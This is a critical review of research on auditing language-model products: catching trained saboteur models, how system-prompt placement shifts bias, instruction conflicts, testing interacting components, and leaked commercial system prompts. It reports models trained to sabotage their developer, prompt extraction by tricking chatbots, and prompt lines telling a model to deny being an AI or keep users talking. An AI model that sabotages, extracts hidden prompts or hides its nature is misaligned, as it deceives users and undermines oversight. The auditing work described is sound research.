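Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested benign models as well as saboteurs in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Pairing a person with an agent is closer to how Anthropic audits its own models before release. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

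Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and tools, so other researchers could give them to human auditors and compare the results with the agent's. The auditors would need to be people who have not read the paper, because it lists all 14 behaviours. The same problem will arise with AI investigators once their training data includes the paper.

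## Moving a demographic fact between system prompt and user prompt

A company that runs a chatbot often knows something about its user, such as their religion or a health condition. The company can put that fact in the system prompt, or the user can mention it in a message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six commercial models respond differently depending on where the fact appears. The audit needed only the API access that any paying deployer has, not the models' weights or activations.

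### The order of authority among instructions

Neumann and colleagues follow OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks the developer first, then the deployer, then the user. In their example, the developer tells the model to be a helpful assistant, the deployer adds that it should suggest healthy recipes, and a user who asks what to cook gets a healthy recipe. The deployer can add to the developer's instructions but usually can't see them, and the user sees neither set of instructions.

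Once the text reaches the model, no software enforces this order. Markers in the text show which party wrote what, and developers train the model to favour the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict, with uneven results. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models sets of instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as different spelling styles for the same field names. Every Qwen model they tested usually followed later instructions over one that came first, in the system message. When OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed any of the instructions, they usually followed the one in the system message. The study did not include closed commercial models, which may behave differently.

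The order also applies only when instructions conflict. A statement that the user is a Christian doesn't conflict with any instruction, so the order gives a model no reason to treat it differently in the system prompt than in the user prompt.

### One fact, five conditions

Neumann and colleagues chose 50 descriptors of people from six categories of data that European privacy law treats as sensitive: race and ethnicity (7 descriptors), political opinion (9), religion or belief (8), trade-union membership (4), health (8), and sex life and orientation (14, including gender). They either stated the descriptor plainly or conveyed it through a set of hints, and put it in either the system prompt or the user's message. A fifth condition left it out.

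| Condition | System prompt | Start of the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| No fact | "You are a helpful assistant." | Nothing |
| Statement in system prompt | "You are talking to" a member of the group, plus an instruction about identity | Nothing |
| Hints in system prompt | Something the person likes, does and values, plus the same instruction | Nothing |
| Statement in user prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | "I am" a member of the group |
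| Hints in user prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | Something the person likes, does and values |

Only the system-prompt versions include an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which complicates every comparison between the two placements.

GPT-4o wrote the hints, and the researchers reviewed them. Some come close to stating the user's group, such as those for the Muslim user, who likes recitations of the Qur'an, fasts during Ramadan and celebrates Eid. Others would fit many people, such as those for the White user, who likes hiking or cycling, follows darts and Formula 1, and values individualism. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and its title indicates that an auditor's choice of cue can change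 the conclusion.

The researchers tested six models, a flagship and a cheaper one from each of three developers. They set the models to pick the most probable token at every step, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

### How negative are the descriptions?

In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, for each of the 50 possible users. That makes 2,500 descriptions for every way of presenting the fact. A small language model trained to classify sentiment then scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to a user from group $i$, the bias for that group is the gap between the most and the least negative description, and the researchers average it over all groups:

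$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}, \qquad \mathrm{Bias} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} B_j$$

Suppose a model describes centrists to three users and the descriptions score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The bias is 0.6, the highest score minus the lowest. If all three had scored 0.7, the bias would be 0, although the descriptions would be more negative overall. The bias therefore measures how much a description depends on the user and reflects little about its average tone. Because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores among the 50 users, one strange reply can raise it a lot.

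The table gives the bias with the plain statement in the system prompt minus the bias with the statement in the user prompt.

| Developer | Cheaper model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

Five of the six models varied their descriptions more when the system prompt identified the user than when the user prompt did, while GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. The gap was wider in the larger model of each pair, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had a wider gap than Google's flagship, so differences between developers matter as much as size. With hints, the gap was about half as large in the Claude models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had no such gap. The researchers report the variation between demographic groups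 but no tests of statistical significance.

Some of the differences are obvious. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists lack courage and conviction. When users stated the same identities themselves, it gave both a neutral paragraph that placed centrists in the middle of the political spectrum.

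### One ranking, from prompt to score

For the second experiment, Neumann and colleagues wrote 40 decision scenarios with GPT-4o's help, covering eight areas such as healthcare, education and disaster response. In each scenario, the model ranks four cases by priority for a scarce resource.

One scenario involves ranking four patients for an organ transplant. By default, a patient has moderate medical urgency, an acceptable organ match, a standard time on the waiting list and support available after surgery. Each of the four differs from the default in one way. Patient A's urgency is critical, B's match is excellent, C has waited longer than usual, and D has limited support after surgery. Ranking the patients therefore amounts to ranking the four criteria, and no answer is plainly correct.

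The researchers gave this scenario to Gemini 1.5 Pro with a Black user. When the user's race was in the system prompt, the model ranked the patients A, C, B, D and explained the ranking in an imitation of Black American dialect. When the user stated their race, it ranked the patients A, B, C, D and answered in ordinary formal English.

To compare two rankings, the researchers use Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of cases that both rankings put in the same order ($n_c$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($n_d$). Four cases make six pairs, so without ties

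$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{6}$$

The two transplant rankings differ only in the order of B and C. Five of the six pairs match, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Since one swap of neighbours lowers τ to 0.67, an average of 0.9 could mean that three rankings in ten contain one such swap and the rest match perfectly.

Each way of presenting the fact produced 2,000 responses per model (50 groups times 40 scenarios), and Neumann and colleagues extracted a complete ranking from almost 99% or more of them. When the fact was stated plainly, putting it in the system prompt moved rankings further from the no-fact rankings than putting it in the user prompt did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the fact was only hinted at, the user prompt moved rankings more in the three larger models. The researchers contradict themselves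 on how model size affects agreement between the two placements. They write in the text that larger models were less consistent, but in a figure caption that they were more consistent.

The experiment had no condition with an irrelevant fact, so it's hard to judge how much of this movement is due to demographics. If adding "You are talking to someone who owns a bicycle" also reordered some of the lists, part of the effect would be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

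In Neumann and colleagues' experiment, the demographic fact describes the person asking for help ranking four patients, and the prompts don't give the patients' race or religion. Their conclusion that system prompts change allocation decisions "about these groups" therefore goes beyond their design. The experiment shows that two people may get different advice on the same question because of who they are. That could be unfair to them, or to the patients if a hospital relied on the advice, but it isn't evidence that Black patients would get fewer organs.

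### What the design isolates, and what it cannot reach

The experiment holds the model, the task and the demographic group constant, and the fact comes before the task in both placements. But moving the fact from the user's message to the system message also changes "I am" to "You are talking to" and adds an instruction to stay true to the identity. A model that writes like a partisan socialist for a socialist user may be obeying that instruction. This explanation fits some replies especially well, such as those in which a model took on the identity itself and began, "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". Neumann and colleagues suggest that models that follow system-level instructions better may be more prone to this kind of bias, which would also explain why the gap was wider in larger models.

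If so, the order of authority worked as intended, and the problem was the deployer's instruction. The researchers could have checked by adding the same instruction to the user-prompt version or removing it from the system-prompt version. The experiment is still useful to deployers, because a company that puts a customer's profile into its system prompt will probably also tell the model to take it into account. But the experiment measures the combined effect of the position and the instruction, so it can't show how much is due to position alone.

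Through the programming interface, Neumann and colleagues could write only the deployer's part of the prompt, and they could not see what instructions, if any, the developers had placed above it. They therefore cannot say whether a developer's hidden rule softened the effect, caused it or played no part. They recommend repeating the work on open-weight models, where researchers control more of the text. Research on image generators has already tested the effect of default system prompts. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) removed them from systems in which a language model first expands the user's request. The expanded text then contained substantially fewer demographic terms, so the default prompts had been adding them to neutral requests.

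### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on 2026 models. Several newer studies test parts of its claim, and some avoid the extra-instruction problem by moving exactly the same text between the system prompt and the user prompt.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared putting an identical block of 160 rules in the system prompt with putting it at the start of the user's message. Moving the block to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in a Claude Haiku model and by 5.1 in a Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash and by 1.8 in another Qwen model, and made no detectable difference in Claude Sonnet 5.

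*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly. The prompt included a note recommending a wrong answer. Moving the note from the end of the system message to the top of the user's message, which keeps its position relative to the question, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points. The placements in *Position is Power* differ in roughly this way, so Ni's result is some reason to think that much of the 2025 gap came from wording. However, a false hint in an exam is very different from a user's religion, and closed models may respond differently.

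Laddha and colleagues found larger effects in the other direction. They put the same labelled instruction at the start of the input, either in the real system message or in a user message. When it conflicted with another instruction in tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file location, every model in every setting followed it less often from the system message, by 6 to 49 points. System placement therefore does not guarantee greater influence, at least when instructions conflict.

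*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in subject. It had twelve models read 3,575 company filings and score each from −1 (bad news for investors) to +1 (good news), based only on the evidence. The prompt presented an investor's outlook either as the model's own role ("you are a short seller", someone who bets that a share price will fall) or as a profile of the user. For the short seller, the profile shifted the score less than the role did, with a median reduction of 73% across the models. The wording also differed between the two versions, so again the effect can't be attributed to a single change. Larger models were not consistently more or less steady, which gives no support to the 2025 finding about size.

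The newer evidence supports the claim that a fact's placement and framing can change a model's judgement, but not the claim that system prompts always have the stronger or more biased effect.

### The argument about interacting components

*Position is Power* examines one component, the system prompt. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue more broadly that audits of models and audits of finished products both overlook effects that arise when components interact. They first made this argument in 2025 with the imaginary mental-health chatbot.

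They start from a description of how companies build these products that few engineers would dispute. Each component changes what later components receive, by adding information, altering the model's behaviour, bringing in personal details, blocking content or changing how it is presented. In the 2026 version of the example, an outside AI service decides whether "I'm feeling overwhelmed" amounts to a crisis. Its answer determines which component acts next, and the case ends with a formal report.

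The premise that each organisation usually sees only its own components is also well supported, since *Position is Power* reports this obstacle.

The argument depends most on the claim that components in combination can do things that none of them does alone. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison from earlier researchers, in which some systems are like a salad, from which a cook can remove one ingredient, and others are like a blended soup, in which nobody can tell which ingredient tastes wrong. They say AI products are often like the soup. The paper offers illustrations but no measurements, apart from a mention of earlier findings that chains of small models lose performance.

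The claim can be tested, because interaction has a simple definition. Let $r$ be the share of messages that the chatbot escalates with neither memory nor counselling guidelines ($r_0$), with one of them ($r_M$ or $r_G$) or with both ($r_{MG}$). The interaction is

$$I = (r_{MG} - r_G) - (r_M - r_0)$$

The interaction is the effect of memory when the guidelines are on, minus its effect when they are off. In an invented example, the chatbot escalates 2% of messages with neither, 5% with memory only, 4% with guidelines only and 20% with both. Memory adds 3 percentage points by itself and 16 alongside the guidelines, so the interaction is 13 points. An auditor who tested memory only with the guidelines off would find just the 3-point effect.

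Ni measured how the effect of a misleading note depends on its content and position. A note that only named the wrong answer caused errors on 10.9% of questions when it was in the system message and 21.7% when it came after the answer options. Adding a persuasive false argument reversed the pattern, with errors on 67.2% of questions when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. The interaction between content and position was about 32 to 35 percentage points, depending on which early position Ni used. A designer who had tested only bare notes would have put outside material early in the prompt, where persuasive false arguments caused more errors.

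Other measured interactions are small. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied the persona in the system prompt, the user's identity and the user's stated opinion together, in five models. The persona alone explained up to 24.9% of the variation in the models' political positions, but each interaction explained less than 3%. For such a system, testing each factor separately would predict the combined behaviour fairly well. But the share of variation explained is an average over all conversations, and a rare combination that causes serious harm would barely affect it.

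Neumann and Singh describe two kinds of existing audit. Model audits run standard tests outside any product, or vary one component while the rest stay fixed. Product audits look at final behaviour and treat the inside as a black box. In 2025 they wrote that neither kind can detect the changes that components make. In 2026 they allow that a product audit may detect such an effect, though it often cannot show that components interacted or which of them were responsible.

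### Would a good end-to-end test be enough?

A sceptic can answer that a product harms people only through its behaviour, so a thorough end-to-end test will find any interaction that matters, even if the testers know nothing about the components.

This is right about detection in principle, and the 2026 paper nearly concedes it. But either transplant ranking looks reasonable on its own, so an auditor would notice the difference only by sending the same question from users with different identities and comparing the answers. That requires several accounts but no inside access.

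Choosing what to vary is harder. The chatbot's counselling protocol switches on only if its memory holds messages about work, so an auditor who opens a hundred fresh accounts with empty memories will never trigger it. To design a good end-to-end test, the auditor has to know that the product has a memory and roughly what it feeds into, which is some of the knowledge the sceptic wanted to do without. The replies offer few clues. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that signal a conflict between instructions and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies in which a model had followed one of two conflicting instructions.

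Tracing the cause of a problem also helps whoever has to fix it, as Asaad and colleagues' study shows. An end-to-end test would have revealed that the assigned role shifted the supposedly neutral score. The researchers also gave every role the same passages from each filing, and on average 69% of the shift remained. Most of the shift therefore came from how the models interpreted the evidence, and improving the document search alone would not have fixed it. This test took only one extra condition because the researchers could control the search component, which an outsider testing the finished product could not have done.

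The objection therefore refutes the stronger 2025 claim but leaves most of the 2026 version intact. Product tests can find many harmful interactions if the tester knows enough to provoke them, but the tests are poor at explaining those interactions.

### What it costs to test combinations

If interactions matter, the direct solution is to test every combination of components, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five components have $2^5 = 32$ configurations if each is on or off, and $3^5 = 243$ if each has three settings. Every configuration needs its own full set of test messages. *Position is Power* used 2,000 rankings for each way of presenting a fact. At that rate, 32 configurations would take 64,000 rankings per model, and 243 would take 486,000.

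Three settings is also a small number. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared eight families of system prompt at three levels of clarity with three wordings each, plus no prompt at all, for a total of 73 configurations of one component. Adding four more components that are each on or off would make 1,168.

Software engineers have a standard way to reduce such numbers. Pairwise testing, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines it, covers every combination of settings for every two components, but not for three or more. For five on-off components, six configurations are enough:

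| Run | Memory | Document search | Guidelines | Safety filter | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | off | off |
| 5 | off | on | on | on | off |
| 6 | off | off | on | on | on |

For any two columns, the six runs include both on, both off, and each on without the other. The saving grows with the number of settings. With three settings per component, 11 runs cover every pair of settings, while testing every combination would take 243.

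No run in the table has memory, guidelines and the safety filter all on, the combination that led the imaginary chatbot to treat a bad afternoon as a high-priority case. A different set of six runs could include that combination but would miss others. Five on-off components have 80 three-way combinations of settings, and each run covers ten of them, so six runs can cover at most 60. Ten well-chosen runs would cover all 80 but still miss many combinations of four or five components.

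Pairwise testing works well if most failures involve only a few factors, an assumption that *TestifAI* (2026) states explicitly. The assumption has held up well enough in ordinary software for pairwise testing to be widely used there, but there is less evidence for it in systems built on language models. Laddha and colleagues tested a similar assumption. They fitted simple models to the outcomes of conflicts between two instructions, then used them to predict which of three or five instructions would be followed. Adding a fixed strength for each source, such as the user or a tool, improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and for 10 of 14 versions and settings of Qwen 3.5, but for only 3 of 10 of the older Qwen 3. In all of them, the predictions improved when the fitted model also included whether an instruction came before or after the task. A table of components that are on or off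 leaves out this effect of order, and five sources can appear in 120 orders.

A failed run also doesn't identify its cause. If the chatbot misbehaves in run 5, any two of the three active components could be responsible, or all three, or the absence of memory may have allowed the failure. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) notes that further tests can then isolate the combination. The auditor would switch off one component at a time, which requires the deployer's cooperation. In some products, certain combinations can't be tested, for instance because the deployer won't run the system without its safety filter.

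Systems that choose their own tools are even harder to audit. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent may select components while it works, so nobody can list the configurations beforehand. An auditor could use records of real sessions to see which combinations occur, and test the common and the most dangerous ones first.

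## What commercial system prompts say, and what users want to know

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues wrote the system prompts for their experiment themselves. Most companies behind commercial chatbots keep their system prompts confidential and instruct the model not to reveal them. Outsiders still obtain many of these prompts, often by tricking a chatbot into repeating its instructions, and post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two studies draw on these collections. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, judged whether individual instructions protect users or work against them. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, sorted prompts by topic and then asked users what they would like to know about the prompts.

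### Are the prompts genuine?

Lin and colleagues took prompts for 88 products from six GitHub repositories: 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants, 9 autonomous agents, 5 search tools and 12 specialised applications. They count successive versions separately, so the sample covers fewer than 88 distinct products. Six generations each of the chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (which makes Grok) account for 18 of the 88.

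The researchers didn't extract any prompts themselves, so they asked the repositories' maintainers how they checked that the texts were real. The maintainers said they extract a prompt several times in separate chats and check that the same text comes back, since a model making up a prompt would probably make up a different one each time.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the same product in the other repositories and measured how much of the two texts matched:

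$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Here $m$ is the number of matching characters, and $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two texts. Of the 88 prompts, 50 had a counterpart in another repository to compare with. The overlap exceeded 70% for 22 of them, and 8 were nearly identical.

A low overlap doesn't show that a text is fake. The collected prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has about 102,000 characters, while another repository's version, which includes full descriptions of the model's tools, has 237,000. Even if the longer text contained every word of the shorter one, the overlap could not exceed 204/339, or 60%. GPT-5's prompt matched its counterpart by only 26%, which the researchers attribute to different dates and tool settings. These explanations are reasonable, but only a quarter of the sample has strong support from a second repository. For the rest, the evidence is largely the maintainers'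 word. A high overlap would also be weaker evidence if one collector had copied from another, which this measure can't detect.

Anthropic and xAI publish some of their prompts, so the researchers could have compared leaked copies with the official text, but they describe no such check. They acknowledge that some prompts may be out of date and that the sample may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract.

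### Scoring an instruction

AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance) has eight dimensions, each with a protective side, scored +1, and a problematic side, scored −1. The examples below paraphrase instructions that Lin and colleagues found in real prompts.

| Dimension | Protective (+1) | Problematic (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply having a human body | Never admit to being an AI |
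| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Skip an action that makes no sense and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Work the user's information into replies without explanation |
| Safety of tools and actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command shows no result, assume it worked |
| User agency | Do what the user asked and no more | Steer the conversation elsewhere unasked |
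| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules ahead of users' requests | Enforce no additional content policies |
| Harm prevention | Address a user's distress instead of the request | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral | Say anything, even if it is offensive |

The researchers tie each dimension to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as Article 12 on privacy. This gives the list a respectable source, but the declaration is too general to show how a particular sentence should be scored.

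Two of the quoted instructions show how the scoring works. One prompt contains the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." The auditor first asks whether the product would still function without the line. It would, so the line is open to audit. The line concerns identity transparency and directs the model to hide what it is, so it scores −1. Another prompt contains "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less." The product would also function without this line. It concerns user agency and limits what the model may do on its own initiative, so it scores +1.

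These two instructions count equally, although most people would surely think the first matters more. The criteria for a +1 are also generous, since even an instruction to stay polite gets a point for fairness.

AISPA leaves out instructions that define the product's main function, which Lin and colleagues call core logic, because of its test of whether the product would still work. For example, they exclude an instruction to store user preferences with a memory tool. If the same sentence adds that the model must never store sensitive information, they score the addition. An auditor using AISPA can therefore credit a limit on what a chatbot remembers, but does not ask whether it should remember anything. If a company built a chatbot mainly to keep lonely people talking, its central instructions might be left out of the audit for the same reason.

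### Dividing the work between a model and people

Checking 88 prompts by hand on eight dimensions would take a very long time, so Lin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 make the first pass. It went through each prompt once per dimension and proposed passages, each with a score and a short reason. It was told to include anything that might be relevant, because people would filter the results. Six trained annotators then divided up the prompts, rejected proposals that the text didn't support, and added passages that the model had missed. Three experts met to settle the labels. They kept a score of −1, which marks a problematic instruction, only if all three agreed, because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation. The count of problematic instructions is therefore probably too low.

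Before starting, all six annotators labelled the same 20 passages, and the researchers report a pairwise agreement of 0.933 without naming the statistic. Six people form 15 pairs, so 20 passages give 300 comparisons, and 280 matches would produce exactly this figure. That suggests simple percentage agreement, which is less impressive than it looks here. About 97% of the final labels are protective. If two annotators ignored the text and gave out labels at random in that proportion, they would still agree on protective or problematic about 94% of the time:

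$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.94$$

The annotators may well have done better than chance, because they probably had to pick the right dimension too, and the practice passages may have included a higher share of problematic ones. But at the rate found in the final data, 20 random passages would contain fewer than one problematic instruction on average, so the exercise could hardly test whether annotators agree about those. A sample with many problematic passages would have been more informative, as would Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from random labelling. Each annotator then worked on a separate set of prompts, so agreement can't be measured in the main data.

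The model's instructions also named the company and the product, and the annotators' software grouped the prompts by company. A Claude model therefore proposed labels for prompts identified as Anthropic's, and Anthropic scored best, with an average of 62.3 protective and 0.1 problematic entries per product. The human rounds reduce the risk of bias toward Anthropic, and a company whose prompts contain many safeguards would score well with any annotator. But reviewers tend to notice a doubtful proposal more easily than a missing one. Repeating the first pass with another company's model would be a simple check. Removing the names would help less, because many prompts mention the product throughout.

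### What the scores show

Lin and colleagues say they reviewed 3,249 instructions, but they report 2,420 entries from 1,818 passages in their results section and don't explain the difference. An entry is one passage scored on one dimension, so a passage that bears on two dimensions counts twice. Of the 2,420 entries, 2,346 are protective and 74 are problematic.

| Products with | Number of 88 | Share |
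|---|---|---|
| At least one protective instruction | 87 | 98.9% |
| Protective instructions in all eight dimensions | 21 | 23.9% |
| At least one problematic instruction | 34 | 38.6% |

The 98.9% means little, given how easily an instruction earns a +1. The 23.9% is harder to interpret. Of the 21 products with full coverage, 14 are general chatbots. That means 38% of the chatbots in the sample have full coverage, compared with 14% of the other products. Lin and colleagues see the low coverage elsewhere as a gap in protection. But a missing instruction is weak evidence of a missing safeguard, because a coding assistant rarely has to deal with a user's emotional distress, and a model's training may already make it refuse dangerous requests without an instruction in the prompt.

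The 34 products with a problematic instruction are more worrying, though the instructions vary in seriousness. The most common kind, found in 18.2% of products, concerns user agency. The researchers trace it largely to agents and coding assistants instructed to carry out a plan without first asking the user to confirm. A programmer who wants a job done over lunch may prefer this, but it also removes the chance to stop the agent before it deletes files.

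Counting instructions also favours long prompts. Between 2024 and 2025 the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers are paying more attention to users. Dividing the averages gives about 1.7 protective entries per 1,000 characters in 2024 and at most 1.3 in 2025, so protective entries grew more slowly than prompt length.

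The researchers also calculate a balance for each product from its protective entries $p$ and problematic entries $q$:

$$\text{balance} = \frac{p - q}{p + q} \times 100\%$$

Venice, a chatbot company, averages 2.0 protective and 3.0 problematic entries, a balance of −20%. If the same three problematic instructions appeared in a prompt with Anthropic's average of 62.3 protective ones, the balance would be 91%, although the user would still face all three. The share of products with at least one problematic instruction is instead biased against longer prompts, because they have more places for one to occur.

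### Grey cases

The experts judged 29 passages from 15 products to be neither protective nor clearly problematic. Some encouraged the model to imitate a human as closely as possible. Others fostered emotional attachment, let users override the model's default behaviour, or relaxed content rules for political or commercial reasons.

These instructions are hard to distinguish consistently from those that scored −1. A prompt that tells the model "Never end or suggest ending the conversation" is rated grey, while one whose chatbot says that it never closes a conversation with its answer, and cleverly changes the subject, is rated problematic. Blanket permission for adult sexual and offensive content is grey, while permission for dark or violent sexual fiction is problematic. The surrounding text may justify the difference in each case, but a company that received the −1 could reasonably ask for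 an explanation.

The choice could also change the headline figure. If the 15 products with grey passages were all among the 34 with problematic ones, the share of products with either kind would stay at 38.6%. If none were, it would be 49 of 88, or 56%. Lin and colleagues don't report the overlap.

### Text and behaviour

Scoring an instruction, however accurately, shows only what the company asked the model to do. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and finds contradictory claims about whether they work. Some studies report that stating values explicitly makes unsafe replies rarer. Others report that models stay unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety rules, or that they follow values from their training more reliably than values added in a prompt.

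*Disclosure By Design* (2026) tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, whereas AISPA's identity dimension scores only the text of system prompts. Most of the systems disclosed this at high rates to begin with, but they failed to in some common uses, and adversarial instructions easily suppressed disclosure. The tests used single questions in English. If the results hold more widely, a prompt that doesn't mention identity may do no harm, but one that forbids the model to say it is an AI will often work. AISPA's −1 scores on this dimension would then be more informative than its +1 scores.

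Lin and colleagues did not run the direct check, a deletion test on each flagged sentence. Such a test would also detect effects that reading misses. For example, a statement of the user's religion or politics can change a model's answers depending on where it appears, but it would probably get no score from reading alone.

### What is in the prompts, by topic

Neumann, Pi and Singh also used people and a language model together, but in the opposite order. They first labelled 41 prompts line by line, using only prompts that companies had published or that the researchers could otherwise verify, and found seven provisional themes. They then used a tool built on language models to search 1,309 prompts for further themes. It returned 240, which the researchers sorted by hand into seven final topics: the AI's role and identity, its capabilities, its communication style, safety and compliance,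 deployment and tools, values, and response quality.

Because people set the categories at the start and the end, the result depends less on the model's tendencies. But the researchers settled disagreements by discussion and do not report how often they disagreed. The tool also identified which topics appear in each prompt.

The collection differs from AISPA's. Of the 1,309 prompts, 1,107 belong to custom GPTs, small chatbots that ChatGPT users set up for one purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. Only 32 came from official sources. The rest are mostly leaked prompts for general products. Four of the repositories also supplied prompts to AISPA, so the two studies are not independent evidence of what companies write.

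Some instructions in commercial prompts are odd. According to RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Neumann works, the prompt for OpenAI's coding tool Codex includes an instruction not to mention goblins, trolls or raccoons unless necessary, reportedly because users had noticed the tool's preoccupation with goblins.

### Asking 109 users

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. All were adults fluent in English who had used a chatbot before. Of the 110 who finished, the researchers excluded one who had answered entirely in French. The remaining 109 came from 19 countries, with more than half from the United Kingdom and the United States, and 44% used AI at least once a day. Only 11.9% had no idea that system prompts existed, while 43.1% knew and 45% had suspected something of the kind.

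The survey opened with an explanation of system prompts and real examples from Anthropic and xAI. Participants divided 100 points among possible benefits of system prompts and another 100 among possible risks. Each then rated three randomly chosen topics from the seven. The last part used mock-up chat screens to ask when and how they would like to see the prompt, and how much influence they wanted over it.

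| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you want insight into system prompts? | Yes 67.9%, depends 21.1%, no 11.0% |
| When? (several answers allowed) | At first use 59.8%, after an update 54.6%, on request in the settings 54.6% |
| In what form? | The whole prompt 27.0%, a summary 22.8%, other forms the rest |
| Do you want influence over them? | Some form 78.9%, none 12.8%, would rather know how companies design them 8.3% |
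| What kind of influence? | Setting preferences 20.2%, choosing from ready-made options 14.7%, automatic adaptation 13.8%, unrestricted editing 8.3% |

People who answered "depends" often mentioned sensitive data, or advice on medical, legal or financial matters. Some wanted to see the prompt only after something had gone wrong, such as an unexplained refusal. Few wanted to rewrite the prompt. One participant didn't want to act as a developer because they worried that their changes might make the output worse.

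Participants were most comfortable with instructions about safety and least comfortable with instructions that give the AI a role or identity. They rated privacy the most important value in a prompt's design, and almost 80% called it extremely important. In AISPA's sample, only about 60% of products had any instruction protecting privacy. The two figures come from different kinds of evidence, and a company can protect privacy outside the prompt, but the mismatch is worth investigating.

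Lin and colleagues slightly overstate the survey's findings when they write that nearly 90% of users demand greater transparency and that over 70% named trust as the central reason. The 89% in the survey includes the fifth of participants who said it depends. About 74% selected trust, but they could choose any number of ten reasons and chose about five on average, so the survey doesn't show that trust was central for any of them.

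### What stated wishes can establish

The survey gives good evidence that people like these participants want more openness when asked. Of the 109 participants, 67.9% answered "yes", and sampling error alone gives a range of about 59% to 77%, still a clear majority. But the sample isn't random, and paid online volunteers who often use chatbots are probably more interested in how chatbots work than the general public. They had also just learned from the survey what a system prompt is and seen examples.

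Saying yes also took the participants no effort. Someone who wants a summary at first use might close it without reading, as people do with cookie notices. Neumann, Pi and Singh acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not behaviour, and cite earlier research showing that most people never change a system's default settings. Companies that already publish prompts could supply better evidence, for instance by recording how many users open them and what those users do next.

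The survey doesn't show how many people would still want the whole prompt published after considering what an attacker might do with it. The researchers showed participants eight arguments against publishing prompts, and most accepted at least one, with 72.5% agreeing that attackers could exploit the wording and 57% that it could help people misuse the system. The researchers emphasise that participants want transparency despite these concerns, but they asked the general question before showing the arguments and did not repeat it afterwards.

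Users may want to see the prompt, but that doesn't show that seeing it would help them. Testing this would take a controlled experiment in which users with and without a summary of the prompt try to predict which requests the chatbot will refuse, or to spot replies that favour the company. The summary may not help much, because several papers in Neumann, Sargeant and Singh's review warn that people who can read a prompt still find it hard to predict what the model will do.

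### Publish, keep secret or submit for review

Companies keep prompts confidential for two main reasons. Describing a safeguard may help attackers get around it, which is the difficulty Neumann and Singh raised, and a competitor can copy a prompt that took months to refine. Lin and colleagues accept that these reasons make secrecy partly legitimate.

Secrecy doesn't work very well, however. *Just Ask* (2026), which presents techniques for extracting system prompts, concludes that secrecy is not achievable with current technology, and AISPA's 88 prompts partly support that view. If determined attackers can get the text anyway, hiding it mainly keeps it from ordinary users. Confidentiality still gives a company some protection, because a leaked copy may be incomplete or out of date, and publication would remove that uncertainty for attackers.

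The security argument is also much stronger for some instructions than for others. It applies to a rule that lists the phrases a safety filter looks for, but hardly applies to an instruction never to suggest ending a conversation. Knowing about the second instruction wouldn't help an attacker, though it might interest a user a good deal. A company could still call that instruction a trade secret, but the claim is less sympathetic because the instruction is a way to keep people talking.

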